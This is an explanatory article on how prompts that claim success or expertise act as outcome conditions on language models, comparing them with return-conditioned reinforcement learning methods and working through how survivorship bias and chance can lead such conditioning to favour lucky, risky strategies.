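# Prompting language models for success, and survivorship bias in their training text

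## Predicting text that follows a claim of success

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) defines one as a language together with a measure that gives every finite sequence of words a probability. These probabilities determine how likely each possible next word is given the words so far, which is what people use in practice. Developers build such a model by running it over an enormous body of text and adjusting it until it predicts well what comes next. This stage is called pre-training, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls a model that has only been through pre-training a base model. In post-training, developers then turn the base model into an assistant by reinforcing helpful and accurate replies in dialogues with a user.

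A prompt is the text that comes before the part the model writes. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) set out the mathematics of prompting in *Large Language Models*. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program holds the prompt's tokens fixed, draws the next token from the model's estimated probabilities given everything so far, adds it to the text, and repeats. The result is an exact sample from the model's distribution over whole texts, restricted to texts that begin with the prompt. This restriction is called conditioning, which means discarding the cases where some statement is false and finding how common each possibility is among the cases that remain. After the words "The soufflé had collapsed, and the cook", a base model produces the kind of text that tends to follow those words in writing.

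If a language model's output is conditioned on its prompt, a user who wants good work has a reason to describe good work in the prompt. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) advised users of GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, to look for a prompt that a human writer would be expected to continue by doing the task. One of their prompts gave a French phrase, then claimed both skill and success: "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". On the larger of two versions of GPT-3, this prompt scored 32.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. OpenAI's original format without examples scored 18.7 when Reynolds and McDonell reran it. The praise may explain little of this gain, though, because a bare template with the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, scored 33.3. On the smaller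 version, the masterful translator prompt scored 26.5 and the bare template 23.5.

Prompt writers still tell models that they are experts. *Principled Personas* (2025) contains templates that match a question to a claim of expertise. A question about what elephants think of humans, for example, gets the opening "You are an expert in zoology." In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected 57,640 prompts from software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that assigning the model a role made up over 45% of all the prompting techniques in them. That figure includes roles that don't claim expertise. Other prompts assert that a plan worked or that a program passes its tests. From here on, "outcome-conditioned prompt" means any prompt that states or implies a good result of this sort before the model writes.

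Prompts that claim success resemble a method from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn to act from scores. That method is known to have the weakness that it can pick actions that scored well by chance. It is harder to tell whether prompts share this weakness, because written text is an unusual record of people's actions and the results.

### Policies, returns and luck

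A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a commuter's policy might be to cycle whenever it is dry and to take the bus nine times out of ten when it is wet. The return is the total score for an episode of behaviour, such as a market trader's profit for the day. A policy's expected return is its average return over many repetitions, and the usual goal in reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

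Luck is the part of an outcome that the actor's choices did not determine. Someone who drives home by the same road at the same speed every evening will arrive early when all the lights are green. One early arrival is therefore weak evidence that the road is a good choice, and the same is true of any single return when outcomes depend heavily on luck.

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that passed a selection without considering those that failed. Scientific American's *How the Survivor Bias Distorts Reality* gives the example of someone who reads a Steve Jobs biography and concludes that the way to found the next Apple is to drop out of college and start a company in a garage. Nobody writes books about the unknown number of people who did this and failed.

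In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) measured how strongly such stories influence readers. They chose five companies worth over a billion dollars, each with one founder who had finished college and another who had dropped out, so they could show everyone the same companies and change only the founders' names and schooling. Participants then bet on whether a graduate or a dropout, drawn from a representative database of startups, had founded a company of that size, and a correct bet paid a dollar. People who had seen the dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout than people who had seen the graduates. Everyone in the analysis had first acknowledged that the examples were one-sided. The experiment tested people, so it does not show how a language model would respond to the same examples.

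### Choosing actions by the score that followed

Return conditioning means choosing actions by predicting what actors did in episodes that reached a stated return. Success conditioning is the same method with a yes-or-no outcome, so it predicts what actors did in episodes that succeeded.

Several researchers proposed return conditioning in 2019. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, started from the problem that a program can learn by imitation only if it has good examples to imitate. Their answer was that a mediocre episode is a perfectly good example of how to get a mediocre score. Label every recorded episode with the score it really earned, train a network to predict the action from the situation and the score together, and no episode goes to waste. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, worked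 on a closely related method, whose name comes from its exchange of input and output. A conventional program predicts the return from the action, while theirs takes the desired return as a command and puts out an action. For small problems they give a formula that needs only counting:

P(action | situation, return) = (episodes from that situation that earned that return and began with that action) ÷ (all episodes from that situation that earned that return)

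Their full version also fixes the number of steps allowed. In larger problems, most combinations never occur in the records, so a neural network has to estimate the fraction. When the network is used, the operator sets the reward input to its maximum, as *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes.

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) brought the idea close to language modelling. They wrote each episode as a sequence (score still to come, situation, action, score still to come, and so on) and trained a GPT-type network to predict the actions. To use it, an operator supplies a target score and a starting situation. The network outputs an action of the kind that usually preceded that score in the data, the program subtracts the points the action earned from the target, and the cycle repeats. Chen and colleagues describe the target as "acting as a prompt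 for generation".

In one test of the Decision Transformer, a player must pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty second room and reach a door in the third. Random play succeeds 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 episodes of random play, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, while plain imitation of the same episodes, with no target score, succeeded 1.6% of the time. The successful players in those episodes picked up the key by chance, but the key works for anyone who picks it up, so copying them is sound.

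Randomness in the environment is a separate problem. Srivastava and colleagues chose their target scores on the assumption that returns like those already seen "are repeatable with high probability", and warned that this assumption fails in arbitrarily random environments. Chen and colleagues left such environments to future work. Later research found that a very high target may "count on luck", in the words of *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026). The next section gives a proof of this failure.

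### A game with one move

The simplest example comes from an online discussion of a forum post by Raymond D (2024), *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible*. A player chooses once between banking, which gives 1 point for certain, and gambling, which gives 10 points with a probability of 1%. Suppose that a losing gamble gives nothing, and that the records hold 20,000 games, in half of which the player banked. The expected counts are as follows.

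| | Player banked | Player gambled |
|---|---|---|
| Games in the records | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Games that scored 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Games that scored anything | 10,000 | 100 |
| Average score | 1 | 0.1 |

All 100 games that scored 10 began with the gamble, so return conditioning on a score of 10 gambles every time, although gambling earns a tenth as much as banking on average. If the same records are instead conditioned on any score above zero, 10,000 of the 10,100 qualifying games, or about 99%, began with banking.

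Bayes' rule shows what drives both answers:

P(action | outcome) = P(outcome | action) × P(action) ÷ P(outcome)

The first factor on the right is how often the action leads to the outcome. The second is how common the action was to begin with, which depends on the data-producing policy, the mix of behaviour that generated the recorded examples. The mix hardly matters for a score of 10, since banking can never produce that score, but it matters a good deal for scoring anything at all. If 99 players in every 100 had gambled, the records would hold 200 games of banking and about 198 winning gambles, and conditioning on scoring anything would lead to banking only about half the time.

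A common action can therefore seem to help players win when it slightly hurts their chances. In the same discussion, Raymond D supposes that 99% of players open a game by slapping a button that has a 1% chance of destroying them. Half of the survivors win, and so do half of the players who left the button alone. Slapping lowers a player's chance of winning, yet about 98.99% of the winners did it. A program that conditions on winning will slap the button almost exactly as often as the players in its data. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that a predictor conditioned on a goal gives the action likely to be observed when the goal is reached, which can differ from the action most likely to reach it.

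### The argument about prompts

The worry about outcome-conditioned prompts carries this reasoning over from game records to written text. It runs:

1. Claims of success in a prompt, including claims of expertise, act as outcome conditions on what the model writes next.
2. Written text over-reports lucky wins. A gamble that paid off is more likely to reach print than the same gamble when it failed.
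3. Conditioning selects whatever accompanied success, whether or not it causes success.

Prompts that claim success steer models towards lucky strategies, which look good among the successes people wrote about but do worse on average when people try them.

Any one of the three premises could be false even if the other two are true. The following sections test each premise, starting with premise 3, which has the simplest mathematics.

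The analogy behind premise 1 is loose in at least one place. Each of a Decision Transformer's training episodes begins with the score it earned, whereas nobody checks the claims in ordinary writing, and a page that promises expert advice may come from an expert, a salesman or a satirist. Post-training is a further complication, because most people use assistants rather than base models. Marks and colleagues argue that an assistant still works largely by prediction, with post-training refining the character whose replies the model predicts, but they are unsure how complete that account is.

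Selective reporting means that people write about some strategies or outcomes more often than others. Premise 2 holds only if this selection favours the strategies that depend on chance, and a surplus of success stories is not enough to show that it does.

The arithmetic of the one-move game supports premise 3, but the game also shows that the result depends heavily on which outcome is specified. A prompt that begins "The investment that made her a billionaire was" resembles a target of 10 points, while "The plan worked" is closer to a target of any score at all.

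## Asking for a high score when chance affects the score

Conditioning on results can go wrong even when the data include every failure. Reinforcement learning researchers have shown that return conditioning can lead to bad choices even with complete records of every episode, unlimited data, and a network that predicts perfectly. Premise 3 can therefore cause problems without premise 2.

In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) apply Bayes' rule to an action given a return:

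P(action | situation, return) = P(action | situation) × P(return | situation, action) ÷ P(return | situation)

As in the one-move game, return conditioning starts from the policy that produced the data and gives extra weight to actions that often led to the outcome, here the exact return requested.

This formula doesn't include an action's expected return. Two actions with the same chance of hitting the target get the same extra weight, even if one is ruinous whenever it misses. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), when the target is high, the method selects actions whose returns have "a high upper tail rather than a high expectation".

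### Conditioning on a whole episode

Most episodes have many steps, and an episode's probability is a product of terms for each of them:

P(episode) = P(start) × P(each action | situation) × P(each next situation | situation, action)

The player's policy fixes the action terms, and the environment fixes the others. News that the episode succeeded changes all of them:

P(episode | success) = P(start | success) × P(each action | situation, success) × P(each next situation | situation, action, success)

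If someone crossed the Atlantic in a bathtub, the sea was probably calm, but that is no reason to expect a calm sea on the next crossing. Likewise, a program that copies the actions from successful episodes has to use them in an environment whose probabilities have not changed.

Levine (2018) works out the consequences in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a tutorial on "control as inference", which chooses actions by how probable they are given success. Each step succeeds with probability e^reward, where rewards are zero or negative. A reward of 0 means certain success, and a reward of −3 means about a 5% chance. These probabilities multiply, so an episode's chance of succeeding at every step is e raised to its total reward.

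Conditioning on success works well here if the environment has no randomness. The episode with the highest return becomes the most probable one, and the probability of the others falls exponentially with the reward they give up. In a random environment, however, the conditioned policy values actions by this rule:

value of an action = reward now + log(average of e^(value of the next situation))

The usual rule in reinforcement learning averages the possible values of the next situation. Averaging their exponentials instead lets one very good outcome dominate the average, however bad the others are.

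Suppose that a safe action always loses 3 points, while a risky one loses nothing with probability 10% and 100 points otherwise. The safe action succeeds with probability e^−3, or about 5%, and the risky action succeeds about 10% of the time. If both actions are equally common before conditioning, conditioning on success picks the risky one about two times in three, although it loses 90 points on average. The 100-point loss almost never appears among the risky action's successes, so the conditioned policy acts as if the lucky outcome were certain.

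Levine interprets the conditioned policy as that of a player who can change the environment's probabilities, with a penalty that grows as the changes get larger. It would make sense for such a player to take risks and then remove the bad outcomes. Real players cannot do this, so Levine's correction keeps the environment's probabilities at their true values and lets the conditioning change only the action probabilities. Actions are then valued by the plain average of their outcomes again. In the example, the safe action is worth −3 and the risky one −90, and the corrected policy almost always plays safe.

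### Experiments with games of chance

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested whether return conditioning fails this way in practice. Their simplest game has three actions. One always gives 1 point, and the other two are gambles that lose points on average. The records come from players who chose among the three at random.

An operator who wants the guaranteed point might condition on a return of 1. One of the gambles also pays 1 point on occasion, and it loses 2.5 points on average. In the records that ended with 1 point, two-thirds of the players had taken the sure thing and one-third had taken this gamble. A policy that copies them averages

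(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) = −0.17

when 1 point was available for certain. These figures imply that the gamble pays 1 point half the time and loses 6 points the other half. The target discards every one of those losses. The target here was also modest, so asking for less than the highest recorded score does not always avoid the problem.

Paster and colleagues go on to prove which goals this kind of conditioning can reach reliably. They call a goal "consistently achievable" if a policy that conditions on it reaches it every time. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, a perfect predictor and a policy that takes the whole episode so far into account. Under these assumptions, a goal that occurs in the records is consistently achievable if and only if, at every step,

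P(next situation | everything so far) = P(next situation | everything so far, goal reached)

In other words, knowing that the goal will be reached must not help predict the environment's random events. When the equality holds, the policy's episodes have the same distribution as the recorded episodes that reached the goal, so the policy always reaches it too. In the earlier game of banking or gambling, a return of 1 meets the condition because only banking produces it, but a return of 10 does not, because anyone who knows the return will be 10 can predict that the gamble wins.

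The theorem fails without the requirement about memory. Paster and colleagues first published a version for policies that depend only on the current situation. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) refuted it with a game that has no randomness, in which the player chooses twice between two options. Suppose the goal is to make the same choice both times. Players who succeeded chose each option half the time at each step. A policy without memory that copies them therefore chooses at random both times and misses the goal in half its games. Paster and colleagues acknowledged the error and corrected the theorem.

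They also tested two harder games. In one, Connect Four, players take turns to drop pieces into columns and try to line up four. The opponent played perfectly, except that when it should have played in the rightmost column, it had a 20% chance of not doing so. The player moved first, so it could force a win with perfect play. It could also stack four pieces in the rightmost column and hope that the opponent failed to block. Half the recorded games came from a nearly perfect player and half from one that always stacked on the right. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

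The other game was a shortened version of 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles and merges equal ones while new tiles appear in random places. A player who made a 128 tile won and scored 1, and any other result scored 0. The records mixed games played by a trained expert program with games played by choosing moves at random.

The researchers compared their own method, ESPER, with the Decision Transformer and Conservative Q-Learning. The Decision Transformer conditions on the return. Conservative Q-Learning is a conventional method that estimates the expected return of actions and deliberately keeps its estimates low. The section on removing luck below describes ESPER. The best possible average in each game is 1.

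| Best average return | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-action gambling game | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.2 or 0.8 (see below) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues give conflicting results for the Decision Transformer in Connect Four. They list a score of 0.8 in their summary, but in their discussion they give a limit of 0.2, which they equate with winning 60% of games. A simpler network with the same return conditioning scored 0.24, which fits the lower figure better. Only the higher score would have beaten Conservative Q-Learning, and both fall short of ESPER. On their project page, they explain that the return-conditioned program sometimes played as though the opponent was going to make its mistake.

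In the game 2048, the researchers trained on amounts of data ranging from 5% of the records to all 5 million frames. With more data, ESPER came closer to its targets, but the return-conditioned program's performance did not change. The mathematics predicts this, because more data only gives that program a better estimate of what the recorded players did before a win.

The experiments are limited evidence about prompts. The researchers designed all three games to expose the weakness, and each result in the table averages only three training runs. In 2048 the return is either a win or a loss, so the Decision Transformer was in effect using success conditioning. The next section describes a guarantee that success conditioning improves on the policy that produced the data, but the Decision Transformer's score of 0.57 shows that an improved policy can still be well short of the best one.

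### When return conditioning works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return conditioning performs close to its target under three conditions:

1. The data cover the target. From every starting situation, at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes earned the return requested.
2. The environment is nearly deterministic. At each step, the reward and the next situation differ from their usual values with a probability of at most ε. The starting situation may still be random.
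3. The target stays consistent, which means that the program subtracts points from it as the player earns them.

For episodes of H steps that each pay between 0 and 1 point, they show that

target − expected return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

If ε is zero and the target equals the best achievable return from each starting situation, the method finds an optimal policy.

The ratio of ε to α matters most. Suppose episodes last 10 steps, the highest possible return is 10, and chance affects one step in 10,000. If a tenth of the recorded episodes reached the target, the bound guarantees an average return within 0.12 points of the target. If only one episode in 10,000 reached it, the bound is about 100 points and guarantees nothing. Episodes that reach a very rare target may all have done so by luck, even if chance rarely affects a step.

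An operator can sometimes avoid the problem by lowering the target, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example where no target works. Suppose that a good slot machine pays 1 point 90% of the time and a bad one pays 1 point 10% of the time, and that players in the records used the bad machine nine times out of ten. The wins then divide equally between the machines:

good machine: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09  
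bad machine: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

A model conditioned on a win picks each machine half the time and wins 50% of games, while always choosing the good machine would win 90%. The only other return to condition on is zero, which does worse. Still, 50% is much better than the 18% that the recorded players won. The method falls short of 90% because the players chose the bad machine so often that it produced as many wins as the good one, despite its low chance of winning each game.

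Later work confirms that near determinism matters. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) studies programs that repeatedly collect new episodes and retrain on them. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, such programs come close to optimal behaviour if the environment is close enough to deterministic. They also found that in an environment with more randomness, a tiny change in its probabilities could make the program's performance change abruptly. These results apply to finite environments and leave out errors from limited data or imperfect networks.

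This may explain why return conditioning did well in its early tests. Paster and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks were simulated robots and Atari video games, which have little or no randomness, so a sequence of actions that worked once will generally work again. Prompting for success is also less of a worry when chance plays no part in the result. A correct method for long division gives the right answer every time, so conditioning on a right answer does not select for luck. Conditioning on a company's success can, because chance affects which companies succeed. Paster and colleagues also count facts that the player cannot observe as a source of randomness, and give conversation as an example. A negotiator may succeed with a blunt opening because the other side was secretly desperate to sell.

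Return conditioning also has trouble with stitching, which means combining the good parts of different episodes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a game of H steps, without any randomness, in which learning the better first move takes on the order of 10^(H/2) recorded episodes, or 10 billion when H is 20. Only very high target returns favour this move, and the recorded players almost never played well enough afterwards to earn them.

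Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, addressed stitching by choosing a new target at every step. The target is the highest return that the data-producing policy could earn from that point on. This helps a program switch from one recorded episode to a better one, but it does not correct for luck. In the game of banking or gambling, the highest return on record is 10, so the program would gamble.

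### Removing luck from the target

Replies to the problem keep the idea of conditioning but change what the program conditions on. Štrupl and colleagues note that Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed upside-down reinforcement learning in 2019, already suggested using expected returns in random environments. The difficulty is to obtain an expected return from records in which every episode has only its actual return. ESPER estimates one by grouping episodes in which players behaved alike, in three stages:

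1. One network reads each complete episode and gives it a label, which places it in a group. Two other networks then use the label. One predicts the player's actions, and training rewards the labelling network when its label helps. The other predicts the environment's next situation, and training penalises the labelling network when its label helps.
2. The program calculates the average return of the episodes in each group.
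3. A policy network learns to predict actions from the situation and the group's average return, in place of the episode's own return.

The penalty in the first stage removes luck from the labels. A label that meant "the gamble paid off" would help to predict what the environment did next, so training discourages the labelling network from using it. The network can still use a label that means "this player gambled", because that helps to predict only the action. Without the reward for predicting actions, the network could avoid the penalty by giving every episode the same label.

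In the three-action game, each ideal group contains one action. The group that took the sure thing averages 1 point, and the group that took the gamble from the earlier example averages −2.5. Gambles that happened to end with 1 point belong to the second group, so a target of 1 now selects only the sure thing. Paster and colleagues also trained versions with different settings on this game, and those whose labels contained more information about the environment's random events performed worse, as the theorem predicts.

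ESPER needs a network that can predict the environment reasonably well, since otherwise the penalty has nothing to act on. Paster and colleagues add that the competition between networks can make training sensitive to its settings. Yang and colleagues object that ESPER does not deal with randomness in the rewards, and that it can confuse different behaviours with the same average return. For example, two routes round a lake might take equally long, but mixing them could lead a walker into the water.

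Yang and colleagues' own method, Dichotomy of Control, conditions on the label itself. A network turns each episode into a label that summarises what the player went on to do. Given the history and the latest action, the label must have zero mutual information with each reward and each next situation. This means that knowing the label does not help predict them, so it does not reveal how chance events turned out. In practice, another network is used to detect such information in the labels, and training penalises the labels for any that it finds.

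A policy network learns to predict actions from the situation and the label, and a value network learns the average return of episodes with each label. A third network learns which labels are likely from a given start. To choose how to act, the program draws many labels, estimates the average return for each, and follows the policy for the label with the highest estimate. It therefore searches for the player's best choices while averaging over the environment's randomness.

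Yang and colleagues prove that a policy given a label will earn, on average, exactly the reward that the value network predicts. They assume that training introduced no errors and that rewards and next situations have the same probabilities in the records as in the real environment. Zero mutual information then means that selecting a label leaves those probabilities unchanged, so the recorded episodes with that label have the same distribution as the episodes the policy will produce.

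Yang and colleagues tested both methods on the game with two slot machines. Return conditioning chose the machines equally often, as calculated above, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible average for every mix they tried. They also used a grid of slippery ice, where the player sometimes slides sideways instead of moving as intended. When 30% of the recorded moves were random and the rest came from a trained program, the Decision Transformer and Dichotomy of Control did about equally well. With 50% random moves, Dichotomy of Control did best at every level of slipperiness. With 70%, the Decision Transformer had little advantage over plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably.

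More recent methods still add separate components to average over chance. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) considers a variant of the Decision Transformer that conditions on the return a player would get against the worst possible opponent. That return is accurate only if the game has no randomness of its own, so the paper's method, CART, adds a function to account for random changes in the game's state. *Cost-Aware Diffusion Active Search* (2026) reports an "optimism bias" in programs that plan a search for hidden targets by generating whole sequences of actions. Part of its remedy is to label the training episodes with expected rewards, much as Schmidhuber suggested.

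### What these repairs would need from text

Levine's repair, ESPER and Dichotomy of Control all require separating the player's actions from the environment's events. Game records store the two separately, but text doesn't. A shopkeeper might write, "I put my savings into the shop, and that spring the railway opened a station across the road." The first clause reports a decision and the second reports luck, but a language model predicts both in the same way, one token at a time. A prompt that says the shop prospered can therefore make both the investment and the convenient station more likely in the continuation.

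The repairs remove luck from the target, but they also require failures to appear in the data as often as they really happen. Yang and colleagues state this as an assumption, and ESPER's group averages depend on it too. In the game of banking or gambling, 10,000 gamblers produced 100 wins and 9,900 losses. If every win were published but only one loss in a hundred, the published accounts would contain 100 wins and 99 losses, and their average return would be about 5 points instead of 0.1. A method that averaged these accounts perfectly would still rate gambling above a certain 1 point.

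ESPER and Dichotomy of Control build their new targets into training, and both need a return for every episode. Someone who types "The plan worked" is using a model already trained on text without such targets. They could instead ask for a plan with a good average result, but this would have the same effect only if the training text contained reliable information about averages. An account of a single venture gives one result, and its writer often can't know how the same plan would have turned out for other people.

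## Asking only for success can improve choices

Return conditioning fails in games of chance because an action's probability of reaching a particular score can be a poor guide to its average score. This problem disappears when every episode ends in success or failure and the player wants only to succeed as often as possible, because the player should then compare actions by their probability of success. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (ICML 2026), Daniel Russo proves that success conditioning never lowers the success rate in such cases, however much the outcomes depend on luck.

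To get an action's new probability, Bayes' rule again multiplies its probability under the policy that produced the data by its success rate, then divides by that policy's average success rate from the same situation. An action that succeeds twice as often as average therefore becomes twice as likely. Lucky wins still raise an action's probability, but failures reduce it by lowering the success rate.

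For a single decision, the new probabilities lead to this result:

new success rate = average of (success rate)² ÷ average success rate

Both averages on the right use the old probabilities. The average of some squared numbers equals the square of their average plus their variance, which measures spread and cannot be negative. The new success rate is therefore at least as high as the old one, and

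relative gain = (standard deviation of success rates ÷ average success rate)²

The relative gain is the rise in the success rate divided by the old rate, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Russo calls the right-hand side the "action-influence". It is zero if the recorded players always did the same thing, or if everything they tried worked equally well.

For the two slot machines in the previous section, the average success rate was 18% and the standard deviation was 24 percentage points. The relative gain is (0.24 ÷ 0.18)², or about 178%, which is the rise from 18% to 50%. Conditioning can therefore improve success rates substantially even when it falls well short of the best policy.

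In longer episodes, the formula is exact for a player who changes one choice and then plays as before. Improving later choices too can only help, so the relative gain from any situation is at least as large as the action-influence in that situation. The new policy will still usually win less often than the episodes it copies, because those were all wins and some were lucky. Russo compares the new policy with all the records, including the losses.

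This also explains what went wrong in Levine's example, where a safe action loses 3 points and a risky one usually loses 100. Conditioning raised the probability of "success" from 7.5% to 8.3%. But Levine's formula gave a loss of 100 points almost the same probability of success as a loss of 10, so the average loss grew from 46.5 points to about 61.

### Small steps

A policy that cannot get worse may still barely improve. Russo gives the example of two slot machines, or "arms", that succeed with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505. The recorded players used each arm half the time and succeeded half the time. Among their successes, 49.5% came from the worse arm and 50.5% from the better one. A policy that copies these proportions has a success rate of

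(0.495 × 0.495) + (0.505 × 0.505) = 0.50005

With enough records, anyone could work out which arm is better and use it every time, which would give a success rate of 0.505. Success conditioning closes only 1% of the gap to that rate. The button-slapping game from the introduction is similar.

Good actions that few people tried also gain little. If the average success rate is 50%, conditioning on success can at most double an action's probability. An action that always works but was chosen only once in 10,000 times would rise to two in 10,000.

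Russo shows that this caution has an exact mathematical form. Many reinforcement learning methods look for the largest improvement within a limited distance of the old policy, to avoid behaviour the data barely cover. Success conditioning solves a problem of this kind without having been designed to. It measures distance by χ² divergence, which is the average squared proportional change in the actions' probabilities, weighted by the old probabilities. A limit of 1 on this divergence would allow an action's probability to rise from 0.01% to about 1%. The same limit on KL divergence, which is more common in reinforcement learning, would allow a rise to about 15%.

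The limit on distance comes from the data, and it equals the action-influence. To a first approximation over long episodes, the policy therefore changes by as much as it improves, so a developer can estimate the gain by comparing the old and new probabilities, without trying out the new policy. This check is less reliable for prompts, because "A brilliant engineer wrote this" may greatly change a model's vocabulary and tone without changing the quality of the engineering.

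Repeating the process adds up the small gains. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that the repeated process approaches the best policy available from the actions in the original data. But the two-armed example would need about 230 rounds to choose the better arm 99% of the time.

### When success means a high score

Russo's guarantee extends to the many goals that are a matter of degree, if the yes-or-no labels reflect the scores fairly. One way to do this is to put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and label each episode a success with a probability equal to its score, so an episode that scored 0.7 has a 70% chance of counting as a success. An action's success rate then equals its average score, so conditioning on success raises the average score. In the game of banking or gambling, conditioning on success with these labels would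 lead to banking about 91% of the time.

In practice, people more often set a threshold and count every score above it as a success. The threshold is a substitute for the true goal, and Russo works out exactly what the substitution does to the first-step gain:

gain from substitute ÷ gain from true goal = (relative spread under substitute ÷ relative spread under true goal) × correlation

The relative spread is the standard deviation of the actions' success rates divided by their average. The correlation measures how closely an action's success rate under the substitute tracks its success rate under the true goal. A threshold can therefore help by separating good actions from bad ones more sharply than the true goal does. This advantage disappears if the correlation is too low, and conditioning makes the policy worse if the correlation is negative.

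Russo illustrates both effects with 100 arms that give rewards between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine average 0.5, but most of their rewards are close to 0 or 1. The remaining arm averages 0.9 and usually gives a reward near that. The recorded players chose among all the arms at random. These distributions give the following results.

| Condition | Good arm meets it | Other arms meet it, on average | Good arm's share afterwards | Average payment afterwards |
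|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Success with probability equal to payment | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Payment above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Payment above 0.97 | 11% | 12% | 0.9% | 0.504 |
| Payment above 0.99 | 1.5% | 7% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 works better than the fair labels because the good arm nearly always passes it and the others usually don't. The turning point is just below 0.97. Above that, the good arm's payments vary too little to reach the threshold often, while the volatile arms still reach it occasionally, so conditioning on such high payments does worse than choosing at random.

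*Follow the Winners* (De Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026), a paper on training language models, found a similar effect in methods that learn from the top-ranked attempts in each batch. It shows that when returns are noisy, such a method treats an option as if its average were closer to the cut-off for the top ranks, so a poor but volatile option looks better than it is. Keeping a larger share of the attempts lowers the cut-off. In one test, the best option averaged 10 points and a trap averaged zero with far more variation. As the variation increased, the paper's own method chose the best option less often, until it was choosing at random. The paper also tested language models on a box-pushing puzzle and on questions that required a search tool, but those experiments did not isolate the effect of luck.

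As in Russo's example, an extreme result in the American music charts was weaker evidence of quality than a merely good one. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes an analysis of 8,297 acts in those charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak between 40 and 45 at best, while the acts with the best prospects for their next single had peaked between 22 and 30. Liu and Tsay attribute this pattern to early luck that word of mouth amplified, whereas the volatile arms in Russo's example produce extreme scores without such feedback.

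### Prompts for modest success and for fortunes

The wording of an outcome-conditioned prompt can make the same difference as the threshold. Suppose 1,000 people put their savings into a broad fund, 1,000 put theirs into a single small company, and all of them write truthfully about the result. Of the fund's investors, 800 keep up with inflation and one makes a fortune. Of the small company's investors, 300 keep up with inflation and ten make a fortune.

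A model that conditions exactly on "my savings kept up with inflation" recommends the fund 73% of the time, but if it conditions on "my savings made me a fortune", it recommends the small company 91% of the time. "This worked" is usually closer in meaning to the first statement, and "this made a fortune" to the second.

The right wording depends on what the user wants. Someone who cares only about becoming rich should prefer the small company, because it makes ten times as many people rich. Problems arise when a user describes a spectacular investment to get a sensible one. Modest wording has a drawback too, since "this worked" doesn't distinguish a small success from a large one. A user who wants the highest average return could miss a risky plan whose occasional large gains more than make up for its failures.

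In these examples, luck affects the outcome after the text is written. Russo treats language generation as a game in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Adding a given token to a given text always has the same result, so the environment introduces no chance during the writing. If success depends only on the finished text, as with the answer to a sum, exact conditioning on success produces a successful text every time.

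A business plan is different, because the same plan can lead to profit one year and bankruptcy the next. Exact conditioning on success weights each plan by how often it works. If a reliable plan succeeds 60% of the time, a long shot succeeds 5% of the time, and the two are equally common, the model writes the reliable plan about 92% of the time. So the role of chance is not by itself a reason to avoid prompting for a successful plan.

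### A sure win that few players managed

Conditioning on success can also undervalue a good strategy. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always wins. Opening with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next, and every other sequence loses.

Suppose that the recorded players chose at random. Of those who opened with a diamond, only a quarter went on to choose two more and win. Half of those who opened with a heart won. Diamonds therefore make up

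(1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3

of the winners' openings, and a policy conditioned on winning opens with a diamond only a third of the time. Yet this policy would never waste the opening. After a first diamond, every winner in the records chose diamonds again, so the policy does the same and always wins. It avoids the better opening because the recorded players usually blundered later, although it would not blunder itself.

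Douglas and colleagues call this "predictor-policy incoherence" and describe the resulting behaviour as overly conservative. The policy is cautious about plans that need several good moves in a row, but not about chance, since it usually gives up a certain win for a coin toss. Longer plans make the problem worse. If the sure win needed ten diamonds instead of three, fewer than one winner in 200 would have opened with a diamond.

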